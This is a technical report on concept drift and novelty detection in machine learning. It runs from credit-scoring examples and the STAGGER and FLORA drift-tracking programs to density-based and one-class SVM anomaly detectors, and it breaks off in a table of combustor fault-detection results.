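# Concept drift and anomaly detection as treatments of novelty, and their limits when the structure of the world changes

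## What novelty means to a system that learns from data

Machine learning programs derive their rules from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions, and they work well only while the cases they meet later resemble those examples. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied failures of this resemblance in two largely separate literatures. One concerns concept drift, a change over time in the process that produces the data. The other concerns novelty detection, or anomaly detection, in which a program models normal data and flags single observations that do not fit the model. Their uses include credit scoring, spam filtering, fraud control, medicine and machine maintenance.

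### A loan model and its assumptions

A bank may want to predict which borrowers will repay. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) uses a major British bank's records of 92,258 customers who took out unsecured 24-month loans between January 1993 and November 1997. Each record has 17 variables for predicting one outcome, "good" or "bad". Of the customers, 8.86% turned out bad.

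The 17 values are the input, X, and the outcome is Y. Learning from this sample means using past pairs of X and Y to find a rule that assigns an outcome to a new X. The bank already knows the outcomes of the customers in the sample, so the rule is useful only if it works for people who are not in the sample.

The usual reason to expect conclusions from examples to carry over to new cases comes from statistical learning theory, which studies mathematically when they do. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) describes a probability distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and outcome. For example, P determines how often a thirty-year-old tenant on a modest salary applies and how often such a tenant defaults. Each example is an independent draw from P. The learner does not know P and assumes nothing about its shape, but the theory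 assumes that P stays the same during training and afterwards.

This is the fixed-distribution assumption. The bank cares about a rule's risk, which is its expected error on fresh draws from P. Nobody can compute the risk without knowing P, so the learner estimates it with the error rate on the sample. If P changes, that error rate estimates the risk under the old P.

Hand suspects that the assumption is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". One reason is that populations change over time. Another is selection. A bank never learns how the applicants it turned away would have behaved, so its records are a distorted sample of the people who will apply next year.

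Every learning program searches a limited set of rules, called its hypothesis space, rather than all conceivable rules. (Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call it a function space, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) points out that machine learning writers often call the hypotheses models.) The hypothesis space of linear discriminant analysis, an old and simple method, contains every rule that multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. The hypothesis space of a decision tree contains every rule that makes a decision through a series of splits, such as whether income is above or below some figure.

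Von Luxburg and Schölkopf divide the gap between a learned rule and the best possible rule into two parts:

risk of learned rule − risk of best possible rule = estimation error + approximation error

Estimation error arises because a learner with a finite sample may choose the wrong member of the hypothesis space. Even the best member may be poor, which gives rise to approximation error. More data reduces estimation error but not approximation error. A larger space lowers approximation error but makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the sample.

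The formula leaves out a further limit. Its "best possible rule" is the best one that uses X, and X has a fixed representation. If gambling debts predict default but none of the file's 17 columns reflects them, no rule over those columns can take them into account, however large the space of rules or however many rows the file has.

Hand's data show what happens when the distribution changes. He built a rule on customers from just before the start of the period and kept its coefficients fixed, and its error rate rose over the years. He then compared a linear rule with a decision tree. He trained both on the odd-numbered customers up to number 4,999 and tested them on the even-numbered ones up to number 60,000, counting errors on the rarer bad customers more heavily. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. Because these were 24-month loans,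 a bank that waited to learn how its first 5,000 customers turned out would have had its model ready at about the time the 40,000th was applying, when the tree's lead was disappearing.

### When the process changes

Concept drift is a change over time in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs X and outcome Y. "Concept" originally meant the relation between inputs and outcome that a learner tries to capture, but later authors often use it for the whole joint distribution at a given time. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) formally defines drift between two moments as a difference in the joint probability of X and Y for at least one value of X.

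Because P(X, Y) equals P(X) × P(Y|X), it can change through either factor. P(X) is the distribution of applicants, and P(Y|X) is the probability that an applicant with given characteristics defaults. A change in P(Y|X) is real drift, where the same application now requires a different prediction. A change in P(X) alone is virtual drift.

Suppose that 80% of applicants are salaried and default at a rate of 5%, while the other 20% are self-employed and default at a rate of 20%. The overall default rate is 8%. The bank then advertises in a trade magazine, and the self-employed come to make up half of all applicants. This change in the mix of applicants is virtual drift. It raises the overall default rate to 12.5%, although the rate within each group stays the same.

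If the mix of applicants had stayed the same but a recession had pushed defaults to 10% among the salaried and 22.5% among the self-employed, the overall rate would again be 12.5%, but this time the drift would be real. The old model's estimate would be too low for every applicant, whereas after the advertisement each estimate was still right and the bank merely had more risky applicants.

So a rising error rate is not enough to identify its cause. A crude rule that predicts "good" for everybody would go from 8% errors to 12.5% in both stories. Hand's classifier deteriorated although the rule itself had not changed, so he reasonably infers that the distributions of customers must have shifted. But the error curve alone is not enough to determine how much of the shift was real drift.

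Lenders can also look at the data directly. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) follows a lending dataset year by year, with 2015 as the baseline. One of its measures is the Population Stability Index, which compares how a variable such as income is distributed across bands in two periods; a value above 0.25 counts as meaningful drift. Applied to one variable at a time, such measures are good at catching changes in who applies, but the income index would not change in a recession that left the mix of applicants the same.

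*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) treats the date of each record as a variable. There is no drift exactly when date and data are statistically independent, meaning that the date doesn't help predict what a record contains. Likewise, there is real drift exactly when the date still helps predict the outcome after all of the record's inputs have been taken into account.

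Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time. Sudden drift is a switch from one distribution to another. Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions alternate for a time. Their example is a reader of property news who starts looking for a holiday house instead of a home but returns to the earlier interest for a while. They call drift incremental when it passes through many small intermediate steps, as when a sensor slowly wears out. Recurring drift is the return of an earlier state, as in fashion, though *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) excludes changes that everyone expects, such as summer heat.

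The remedy depends on the pattern of drift. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), work on sudden, gradual and incremental drift aims to lose as little accuracy as possible and recover quickly, while work on recurring drift aims to find the old concept that fits best.

### When one item does not fit

Novelty detection judges observations one at a time. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) posits a "law of normal behavior", a distribution over the data that a given task treats as normal, and defines an anomaly as a point whose probability density under that law is at or below a threshold. In practice the law is almost always unknown, so a program estimates it from normal examples, or learns a substitute for it, and gives each new observation a novelty score that measures how far it departs from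 the model. The program flags any observation whose score exceeds a set threshold. A high threshold misses some anomalies and a low one raises false alarms, and because normal cases vary a great deal, there is seldom a setting that avoids both.

At the bank, an anomaly might be an application from a 25-year-old man who reports twenty years with his current employer, though each figure is ordinary by itself.

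Four terms are used for such cases, and Ruff and colleagues explain three of them with a model of cats. A dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it is improbable but still comes from the distribution of normal data. A newly bred kind of cat is a novelty because the distribution of normal data has gained a new region, and the model should expand to include it. Ruff and colleagues then call all of these anomalies, because they consider the methods essentially the same.

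The fourth term, out-of-distribution input, means an input from a different distribution than the training data. In image classification, it usually means, more narrowly, a picture whose class was absent from training, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). Authors use these terms differently, and some use them interchangeably. In astronomy, for example, *SNAD* (2026) reserves "outlier" for whatever an algorithm scores as unusual and "anomaly" for what is of scientific interest.

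Although the terminology is inconsistent, drift detection and novelty detection differ in a basic way. Drift detection tests whether the process generating the data has changed, while novelty detection tests whether a particular item fits the data already seen. Either can give a clear result when the other detects nothing.

In the recession example, the mix of applicants is the same as before, so any novelty score computed from the application form has the same spread of values, and the detector flags no more people than it did before the recession. Only the outcomes reveal the change, and at Hand's bank the full set took two years to arrive. The implausible man of 25 is the reverse case, because his form should be flagged but the model needs no revision. Gama and colleagues list telling true drift from such one-off deviations among the main challenges of their field. Lu and colleagues explain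 that a single instance cannot carry enough information to infer the overall distribution. A drift detector therefore needs a window of recent examples to compare with earlier ones.

The line between anomalies and drift is not always clear. Ruff and colleagues also recognise group anomalies, sets of points that are anomalous together even if each looks normal alone, such as a cluster of similar network attacks. If the cluster keeps growing, some people will eventually call it drift.

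### When the structure changes

None of the examples of drift so far change the columns of the bank's file or its list of outcomes. *Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) names four things that conventional machine learning holds constant: the set of classes, the set of features (the variables in X), the data distribution and the learning objective. It shows how each can change in a system that monitors forest disease through sensors. An invasive pest causes a disease that nobody had listed. Batteries run out and new sensors are installed, so the variables change. A model trained on summer data has to work in winter. Once accuracy is high enough, the objective becomes saving energy.

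Only one of Zhou's four problems, the winter one, is purely a change in distribution. The other three are structural changes, which here means changes in which variables, categories, relations, mechanisms or goals exist, rather than in how often known things occur.

The same can happen to the loan model. Suppose the bank begins to grant payment holidays. Some borrowers now neither repay on schedule nor default, and they form a new category that a model with two outcomes cannot represent. Or suppose lenders start to share records of what each borrower owes elsewhere. The file gains an eighteenth column, a new variable for which no rule in the old hypothesis space has a weight. Or suppose a new law lets borrowers cancel a debt through a short court procedure. Default used to follow mostly from lack of money, and now a solvent borrower may choose it. The columns are the same, but a new rule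 connects them to the outcome.

Some events are hard to assign to one kind. Hand mentions that lenders commonly define default as falling three months behind with repayments, and that four months might be better if economic conditions changed. A bank that made the switch would find real drift in its data, with fewer customers labelled "bad" for the same applications. The drift would come from the new definition of Y, although no borrower had done anything differently.

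*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) uses a seven-level hierarchy of novelty: new objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules and goals. The formal theory in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) also allows for novelty without structural change, since a change in a distribution's parameters can count as a novelty in the world even if no new object appears.

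Econometricians use "structural change" or "structural break" to mean that the coefficients of a regression shift at some date while the variables and the form of the equation stay the same. In this report, that is real drift, and "structural" means nearly the opposite.

The claim is that concept drift methods and novelty detection handle changes in a probability distribution, but not changes in the variables, relations and mechanisms behind it. Handling a change involves two separate abilities, detection and accommodation. Accommodation means revising the model so that performance recovers. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* describes detecting, characterising and adapting to "structurally unexpected environmental changes" as a critical goal for machine intelligence, which includes both abilities. A detector might well signal a change when the payment holidays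 begin, since a structural change usually disturbs some distribution as well. It is harder for the system to then recover without a person first adding the missing outcome to its list.

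## Two early programs that follow a changing concept, STAGGER and FLORA

Hand's loan rules lost accuracy because nobody revised them. A program that revises its own rules after every case avoids this, but when a prediction fails, the rule may be out of date or the case may have been an odd one, and a single failure doesn't show which. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, illustrate the problem with the weather. A low barometer reading sometimes brings rain and sometimes doesn't, which is noise. After a volcanic eruption, signs that used to announce rain may stop doing so, which is drift.

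Schlimmer and Granger's program STAGGER was an early attempt to distinguish noise from real change in a concept. The FLORA programs, which Widmer and Kubat describe in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, followed about a decade later and had to make the same distinction.

### A world of 27 blocks

The test world consists of blocks that vary in size (small, medium or large), colour (red, green or blue) and shape (square, circular or triangular), which makes 27 kinds. The program sees one block at a time, predicts whether it belongs to the target concept, and then receives the right answer. The target concept is "small and red" at first, then changes without notice to "green or circular" and later to "medium or large".

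Three of the 27 kinds are small and red, 15 are green or circular, and 18 are medium or large. A program that had learned "small and red" would misjudge 16 of the 27 kinds after the switch to "green or circular". The next switch, to "medium or large", is milder and changes the correct label of 13 kinds. Kolter and Maloof (2007), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, point out that "small and red" and "green or circular" share only one positive kind, the small red circle, so a learner has to discard nearly everything it knew.

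Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva, in *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments*, write each of the three concepts as a probability distribution. All 27 kinds of block are equally likely in each distribution, and only the labels differ. This is real drift with no virtual drift, so a novelty detector would miss it, as it would miss the recession at the bank.

### How STAGGER weighs its evidence

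STAGGER starts with nine terms, one for each attribute value, such as size = small or colour = red. Each term has two weights. Logical sufficiency (LS) measures how much the presence of a feature F raises the odds of a positive outcome O, and logical necessity (LN) measures how much its absence lowers them.

LS = P(F | O) / P(F | not O)

LN = P(not F | O) / P(not F | not O)

An LS or LN of 1 means the feature is irrelevant. A feature that is a useful sign of a positive block has an LS well above 1 and an LN well below 1. To estimate these weights, the program counts how many positive and negative blocks have each feature and how many lack it.

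The table gives the values that would result if the program saw each of the 27 kinds exactly once under a concept and had no older counts.

| Term | LS, "small and red" | LN, "small and red" | LS, "green or circular" | LN, "green or circular" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| small | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| green | 0 | 1.6 | infinite | 0.4 |
| circular | 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.4 |
| small and red | infinite | 0 | 0.4 | 1.12 |

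Redness turns from evidence for the concept into evidence against it, and smallness stops mattering.

To make a prediction, STAGGER multiplies the prior odds of a positive case by the LS of every term that matches and the LN of every term that doesn't. It predicts "positive" if the result is above 1. In Schlimmer and Granger's example from a small weather dataset, the day is rainy, cool and windy with normal humidity. The prior odds are 1.09, the LS values of the matching terms multiply to 1.02, and the LN values of the others multiply to 1.28. The resulting odds are 1.42, so STAGGER predicts a positive case, but the case was negative.

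### How STAGGER builds new terms

Weights on single features cannot express every concept, so STAGGER also searches for combinations, but only after a mistake. If it wrongly predicted "positive", its description is too general, and it joins two promising terms with "and". If it wrongly predicted "negative", it joins two terms with "or". After either mistake, it may also negate a term that predicts badly.

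In the weather example, STAGGER joins "humidity = normal" (LN 0.81) and "windy = false" (LN 0.83). If the new term's LN falls below 0.81, STAGGER removes the two original terms but stores them with the new one. If the new term's weights level off first, STAGGER discards it. On the 14 cases of this dataset, STAGGER ends up with "normal humidity and no wind, or overcast", which is right for 12 of them. The remaining weighted terms get the other two right.

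The stored parents allow STAGGER to follow drift. When an established term falls below the standard it once had to meet, the program removes it and reinstates the parents. After the switch to "green or circular", the LN of "small and red" climbs from around 0 towards 1.12, so STAGGER removes the term. Meanwhile, the program keeps missing green blocks and circles, which prompts it to try terms joined by "or".

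An idea from experiments on animal conditioning keeps STAGGER from doing the same whenever the data are noisy. A rat can learn that a signal predicts something unpleasant even if the signal sometimes occurs alone. Schlimmer and Granger expected that it also learns if the unpleasant event sometimes occurs alone. If both happen, even a few times, learning fails. LS and LN behave similarly. They tolerate errors that all go in one direction, like those of a leaky rain gauge that sometimes reads too low but never too high, and drop sharply in value when errors go both ways. In a second paper from the same year, *Beyond incremental processing*, Schlimmer and Granger gave the program random labels for a quarter of the positive cases after it had learned a concept, and its accuracy did not suffer.

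This tolerance probably causes the program to treat some real changes as noise. Suppose that "small and red" narrowed to "small, red and circular". The old term would still match every positive block but would now also match some negative ones, so all its errors would go in one direction. The program defines such errors as noise, so its rule for removing a failed "and" term would not apply.

### FLORA's window and its three sets

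Widmer and Kubat begin with the reason a concept might change, which they call a hidden context. Kubat had earlier built a program that learned when a computer in a cluster was overloaded and should pass on some of its work. The program's only inputs were the lengths of the queues for processors and disks. The queue lengths that indicated overload depended on the mix of jobs, which changed over time and was not among the inputs.

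FLORA's response is to trust only recent examples. It keeps a window of them, adds each new one, and drops old ones, which Widmer and Kubat call forgetting. From the window it builds description items, each of which is a single attribute value or several joined by "and". It sorts the items into three sets:

- ADES holds items that match only positive examples in the window. A block that matches any of them counts as positive.
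- NDES holds items that match only negative examples.
- PDES holds items that match some of each. FLORA does not use them for prediction but keeps them in reserve.

When a new positive example matches nothing in ADES, FLORA generalises an existing item just enough to cover it. If the generalised item would also cover something in PDES or NDES, FLORA adds the example's full description to ADES instead. Any item in NDES that matches the new example moves to PDES. FLORA handles negative examples the same way, with ADES and NDES swapped. When an example leaves the window, FLORA lowers the counts of the items it matched, and an item in PDES that no longer matches any negative example in the window moves to ADES.

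The remaining question is how long the window should be. A short one holds too few examples to support a stable description, while a long one preserves outdated ones. Theory gives some guidance for slow drift. Widmer and Kubat cite a result by Helmbold and Long that a learner can keep its error below ε if successive concepts disagree on a random example with probability no greater than

c · ε² / (d · ln(1/ε))

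where c is a constant and d measures the richness of the class of concepts. This allows only very slight changes from one example to the next. The block concepts change rarely but drastically, with the first switch relabelling 59% of the blocks, and so Widmer and Kubat chose a rule of thumb over a guarantee.

The rule uses two signals. One is recent accuracy. The other is coverage, the number of positive examples that ADES covers divided by the number of attribute values it needs to describe them. A concise description that covers many examples scores high. After each example, FLORA2, the first version with this rule, does one of the following:

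- If coverage is below 1.2, or accuracy is below 70% and falling, it drops the oldest 20% of the window.
- If coverage is above 8 and accuracy above 70%, it drops two examples, so the window shrinks by one.
- If coverage is above 4 and accuracy above 70%, it drops one, so the window stays the same size.
- Otherwise it drops none, and the window grows.

Widmer and Kubat set these thresholds by hand and admit that this is unsatisfactory. Later drift detectors put a statistical test in their place.

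### One switch, followed by hand

Suppose the target is still "small and red" and the window holds nine blocks. From oldest to newest, they are a large green square, a small red square, a small green triangle, a small red circle, a large blue triangle, a small red triangle, a medium blue square, another small red triangle and a small blue triangle. The four small red blocks are positive examples and the other five are negative. FLORA2 has "small and red" in ADES, "green" and "blue" in NDES, and nothing in PDES.

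Now the concept becomes "green or circular". The table shows five invented blocks, all of which the program misclassifies. A fifth of the window is rounded to a whole number, and the third mistake is assumed to bring recent accuracy below 70%.

| New block and true label | ADES afterwards | PDES afterwards | NDES afterwards | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium green square, positive | small and red; medium green square | green | blue | 10, cut to 8 |
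| large green circle, positive | small and red; green | empty | blue | 9, cut to 7 |
| small red square, negative | green | small and red | blue; small red square | 8, cut to 6 |
| large blue circle, positive | green; large blue circle | small and red; blue | small red square | 7, cut to 6 |
| medium red circle, positive | green; circular | blue | small and red | 7, cut to 6 |

The first green block contradicts the item "green" in NDES, so FLORA2 moves that item to PDES. It cannot generalize "small and red" to cover a medium green square, so it adds the block's full description to ADES. ADES now uses five attribute values to cover five positive examples, which gives a coverage of 1.0. This is below the threshold, so the program drops the two oldest blocks.

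With the next block, the old small green triangle leaves the window too. It was the last negative example that "green" matched, so "green" moves into ADES and replaces the longer descriptions of green blocks. FLORA2 had already learned "green" as a description of negative blocks, and it now reuses the item to describe positive ones.

The small red square then contradicts "small and red". When the medium red circle arrives, FLORA2 generalises "large blue circle" to "circular", which completes the new concept. Coverage would have taken longer to fall if the window had held more small red blocks at the start. In the typical run that Widmer and Kubat plot, the window grows briefly after a switch before it shrinks.

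### What the experiments found

In Schlimmer and Granger's test, STAGGER's accuracy fell immediately after each change of concept and then recovered. The program found the exact definition of each of the three concepts and ranked it above every other term. The number of terms it was considering jumped after each change, as it reinstated stored parents, and fell again as it settled on a new definition. When the program trained more than four times as long on each concept, it recovered much more slowly, because its counts summarize everything it has seen and a long history takes longer to outweigh. Schlimmer and Granger welcomed this result, since animals also give up well-practised habits more slowly.

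Widmer and Kubat trained FLORA2 on 40 blocks per concept and tested it on 100 new random blocks after each training block, averaging the results over ten runs. Its accuracy also dropped sharply at each change of concept and soon returned to nearly 100%. They judged it about as quick as STAGGER, though they were comparing their curves with published ones.

Kolter and Maloof reimplemented STAGGER and compared it over 50 runs with their own method, which keeps a pool of learners that vote and adds a new learner after a mistake. STAGGER was slightly better on "small and red" and about equal on "medium or large", but notably worse on "green or circular". They attribute this to the difficulty of refining an old description into its near opposite, compared with starting a new one alongside it. This explanation fits STAGGER's slow recovery after long training.

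Widmer and Kubat also varied the kind of drift. In tests with six yes-or-no attributes instead of blocks, FLORA2 recovered faster when the new concept resembled the old one. They also made some changes gradual, so that for 50, 100 or 200 examples some labels followed the old rule and some the new one. Sudden changes were easier to detect, but even with the slowest change FLORA2 usually regained high accuracy soon after the transition ended.

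FLORA3 adds a memory for recurring drift, where it stores stable descriptions. When the window rule signals drift, the program looks for the stored description that best fits the current window, rebuilds it from the examples there, and adopts the result if it is more concise than the current description. Widmer and Kubat cycled through the three block concepts three times. "Small and red" returned in the fourth period, and from then on FLORA3 recovered faster than FLORA2 in almost every period. It did worse than FLORA2 in the third period, because "medium or large" was new and the program sometimes reinstated an old description by mistake. It usually stored between four and seven descriptions, although there were only three concepts.

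FLORA3 handles noise badly, since a single mislabelled block can expel a good item from ADES. FLORA4 instead tracks how often each item has been right within the window. It keeps an item in ADES as long as the item's accuracy is clearly higher than the overall share of positive examples, judged by 80% confidence intervals. FLORA4 reacts a little more slowly to a switch but recovers fully sooner, even on clean data, because one leftover example from the old concept can no longer block a good new item. With random labels on 20% of the training blocks, which makes about 10% of the labels wrong, FLORA4's accuracy rose to roughly the level the noise allowed, while FLORA3 struggled. With random labels on 40% of the blocks, FLORA4 still recovered, though only slowly on the concept "medium or large".

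### What was new and what was fixed

In all these experiments, only the labelling of familiar blocks changes. The attributes, their values and the two categories stay the same, and the programs receive the correct label after every prediction. There are 2^27, or about 134 million, ways to divide the 27 kinds of block into positive and negative, and both programs can express every one of them. The right answer is therefore always in the hypothesis space, and the programs' task is to find it again after each change.

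STAGGER can extend its vocabulary. Schlimmer and Granger show this with a chess endgame in which the program has to decide whether Black's knight is safe. Sixteen attributes describe the board, such as the distance between two pieces. The researchers first trained STAGGER on an easier question, whether the black king can move next to the knight. The sixteen attributes give the 95,480 distinct boards only 3,259 different descriptions, and the rule that STAGGER found is right for more than 99% of these descriptions. The program then added the answer to every board's description as a seventeenth attribute and used it to learn when the knight is safe. Without this preparation, a person would have had to define that attribute. But the program calculates the new attribute from the original sixteen, so it can't distinguish two boards that agree on all of them. The language also has no way to express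 that two objects are the same colour, for example, because that is a relation between objects.

FLORA does not represent the hidden context. It detects a fall in accuracy, but its descriptions do not include the mix of jobs that caused the fall. Even FLORA3 stores only the old rules, not the circumstances in which they held, and it tests them on the window to determine which one applies. Widmer and Kubat acknowledge that the contexts are not explicit and suggest adding labels for them, so that a program could learn, for instance, that winter follows autumn. Harries, Sammut and Horn (1998) took a step in this direction in *Extracting Hidden Context*, with a method that clusters a complete dataset afterwards to identify periods with a stable context. Kolter and Maloof describe a later system of Widmer's that uses context directly and learned the block concepts faster than its base learners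 alone, but in that experiment the context was an extra variable in the data.

Suppose that the blocks also differ in weight, which is not among the attributes, and that the target concept becomes "heavy". If half the blocks of every kind are heavy, then two small red squares can have different labels, and no rule about size, colour and shape is right more than half the time. STAGGER's weights would all move towards 1. FLORA2 would keep filling ADES with full descriptions of single blocks, coverage would stay low, and the window would keep shrinking. In FLORA4 hardly any item would predict well enough to enter ADES. These are all signs of change, so the programs would in a sense detect it, but they would have no way to recover.

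The problem would be harder to notice if weight were correlated with size. Suppose 90% of large blocks are heavy and 10% of the others are. Both programs could then settle on "large" and be right nine times out of ten. They would receive the same kind of data if the concept really were "large" and a tenth of the labels were wrong. Widmer and Kubat designed FLORA4 to tolerate such errors, so nothing in the data would lead it to reject "large".

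Either program could learn "heavy" quickly if someone added a column for weight, because "heavy" would then be a single attribute value. Schlimmer (1987), in *Learning and Representation Change*, recognised that a program's language for representing concepts limits what it can learn, and he extended STAGGER to continuous attributes. The extended program could use weights in grams, but only if someone weighed the blocks first.

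## Learning what is normal from mammograms, machines and patients

STAGGER and FLORA can follow a changing concept because they receive the correct label after every block. Engineers who monitor jet engines have few such labels. *Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Support Vector Machines* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2014) describes engine records with many thousands of hours of normal flight and very few failures. Engineers won't destroy engines to collect more examples, and the few failures on record are a poor guide to the next one. A machine with millions of parts can fail in more ways than anyone has listed. What is normal also varies from case to case. A heart rate of 50 beats per minute can be a bad sign in one hospital patient and ordinary in a healthier patient of the same age.

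Normal data, by contrast, are plentiful, so in the 1990s researchers in medicine and engineering turned to novelty detection, which some call one-class classification because the program trains only on the normal class.

### Mammograms and oil pipelines

British breast screening produced three million mammograms a year in the mid-1990s. In *Novelty detection for the identification of masses in mammograms*, Tarassenko, Hayton and colleagues (1995) wanted a program to pick out mass-like structures in them. The standard method was to train a neural network on examples with and without masses to minimize its mean squared error. They warned that such a network would ignore the masses because there were so few examples of them.

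For example, suppose that 5 images in 1,000 contain a mass, and that the network should output 1 for these and 0 for the rest. A network that always outputs 0 is useless, but its mean squared error is only 0.005. A better network might pick out 50 suspicious images that include all 5 masses, but the output that minimises its error on those 50 is still only 0.1, much closer to "no mass" than to "mass".

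Tarassenko and colleagues instead used the many mammograms without masses to learn a description of normality. They treated whatever departed from this description in new images as a candidate mass, and they presented a sample of results from a standard database. They intended the system as a prompting aid for radiologists, so a false alarm does fairly little harm, since it only leads to a second look. But a program trained only on mammograms without masses can't tell a mass from any other oddity, so it might well flag a flaw in the film too.

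Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, instead used novelty detection to check whether a neural network's output could be trusted. A network produces an output for any input, including one that differs greatly from its training data. Bishop applied the method to monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry several fluids at once. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* explains that gamma beams sent through such a pipe carry information about how the fluids are arranged, but the arrangements vary so widely that it is hard to work out the share of each fluid. A network can learn to do this from examples, but its answers become suspect for arrangements that the examples did not include. Bishop described a numerical procedure for assessing how novel an input is, and studied how novelty relates to the reliability of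 the network's output.

The procedure relies on estimating a probability density, which is high where training examples are crowded and low where they are sparse. A common estimator places a small bell curve on each of the n training examples and averages the curves:

p(x) = (1/n) × Σ exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

Here xᵢ is the i-th training example and σ is the width of the curves. For a heart-rate monitor, take five normal readings from one patient, 62, 66, 70, 74 and 78, and let σ be 4. A new reading of 72 has a density of 0.049. A reading of 50 has a density of 0.00023, about 215 times lower. The negative logarithm of the density can serve as the novelty score, which is 3.0 for the reading of 72 and 8.4 for the reading of 50. With a threshold of 6, the program flags only the reading of 50. If the training readings were 42, 46, 50, 54 and 58, from a fitter patient, the same reading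 of 50 would score 3.0 and pass.

Clifton and colleagues chose σ by Bishop's method, which derives it from the typical distance between neighbouring training examples. Like Bishop, they found that the exact multiple of this distance made little difference. The approach is sensible for heart rates and pipe measurements, though density models of photographs later failed in a way that few people expected.

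### A boundary instead of a density

In *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000) argued that estimating a whole density is unnecessary, because a novelty detector only needs the boundary between normal and abnormal. They also pointed out that densities depend on how one expresses the data. For example, if heart rates of 50 and 100 beats per minute have the same density, converting the readings to seconds between beats makes the density at 100 four times the density at 50. The probability that a reading falls in a given region stays the same after the conversion.

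Their method adapts the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. With only one class available, they separated the data from the origin, the zero point of the space in which the data lie. This would often be impossible with the raw data, so they first map each example x to a point Φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions. The program never computes Φ(x) itself. It only needs a kernel, a function that gives the inner product of two mapped points, such as

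k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / c)

where c sets the width. The kernel equals 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 for distant ones. All mapped points are therefore at distance 1 from the origin, and the angle between any two is less than 90 degrees, so some plane always has all of them on one side and the origin on the other.

To find a good plane, the program solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νℓ)) × Σ ξᵢ − ρ

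subject to w · Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The plane has direction w and offset ρ, and its distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖. The first and last terms push it outwards, so that the normal region becomes small. The middle term is a penalty, where ξᵢ measures how far training example i falls short of the plane and ℓ is the number of examples. The solution gives a novelty score for any new x:

score = ρ − Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

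The program flags x if the score is above zero. The αᵢ are weights that add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νℓ). Most are usually zero, and the examples with positive weights are the support vectors. When ν = 1, all examples get the same weight, and the sum becomes a density estimate like the one for the heart rates, up to a constant factor.

The parameter ν (nu) is a number between 0 and 1 that a person picks in advance. It is an upper limit on the fraction of training examples outside the boundary and a lower limit on the fraction that are support vectors, the examples with positive weights. Both limits hold because the weights add up to 1 and each has a maximum. With 500 training examples and ν = 0.05, no weight can exceed 1/25. Every example outside the boundary has the maximum weight, so at most 25 can be there, and at least 25 examples must have positive weights for the total to reach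 1. Schölkopf and colleagues proved that under mild conditions both fractions approach ν as the sample grows. In a small test with ν = 0.5, 43% of the points were outside and 54% were support vectors. With ν = 0.1, the figures were 3% and 24%.

They also proved a limit on false alarms, meaning how often a new example from the same distribution falls outside the region by a certain margin. They proved no such limit on missed faults, which would require some assumption about what faults look like.

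A test on real data used 2,007 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, a set already known to contain badly cut-out and mislabelled digits. The program trained on these images and then ranked them by novelty score. Most of the 20 highest-scoring images were atypical or mislabelled. This check by inspection does not show how many bad images the ranking missed.

To find mislabelled digits, Schölkopf and colleagues had to add each image's label to the data as ten extra columns. They wrote that there would be no hope of finding these errors without the labels. A neatly written 3 labelled as an 8 looks normal as an image, and only the combination of image and label is unusual. The same problem arose with the blocks whose weight nobody had recorded.

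### A burner and a hospital ward

The plane separates normal from abnormal at a score of zero, but in practice engineers often set their own threshold. They commonly hold back a fifth of the normal data and use its highest score as the threshold, so one strange reading in that fifth can make the detector much less sensitive. Several researchers tried to reduce such arbitrary choices. *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, for example, describes a detector that models normal data as a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clusters, and uses one threshold both to grow the model and to flag novelties.

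Clifton and colleagues converted the scores of the one-class support vector machine into probabilities. This normally requires examples of both normal and abnormal data, so they generated artificial ones by scattering random points in a sphere around the real normal data. Points far from every real example count as abnormal, and points close to one count as normal. The program sorts the artificial points by novelty score, gives the normal ones a 0 and the abnormal ones a 1, and averages neighbouring values wherever a higher one comes before a lower one. For example, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. The resulting values are probabilities that never fall as the novelty score rises, and the program flags anything above 0.5. Because this conversion uses artificial data, the program can use all of the real normal data for training.

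The first test was on the combustor of an industrial gas turbine. Heat and sound pressure in a combustor can reinforce each other until the flame becomes unstable, which can destroy the machine. The researchers measured the fuel pressure and two kinds of light from the flame a thousand times a second. They ran the burner steadily, then provoked instability by sending more fuel to the main burner and less to the pilot burner. The program divided the measurements into windows of 64 readings and reduced each window to two numbers. The table shows the first window that each method flagged.

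| Run and channel | Fault begins | One-class SVM | With probabilities | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fuel pressure | 42 | 47 | 43 | 47 |
| 1, light from carbon radicals | 42 | 45 | 45 | 46 |
| 1, all light | 42 | 45 | 44 | 46 |
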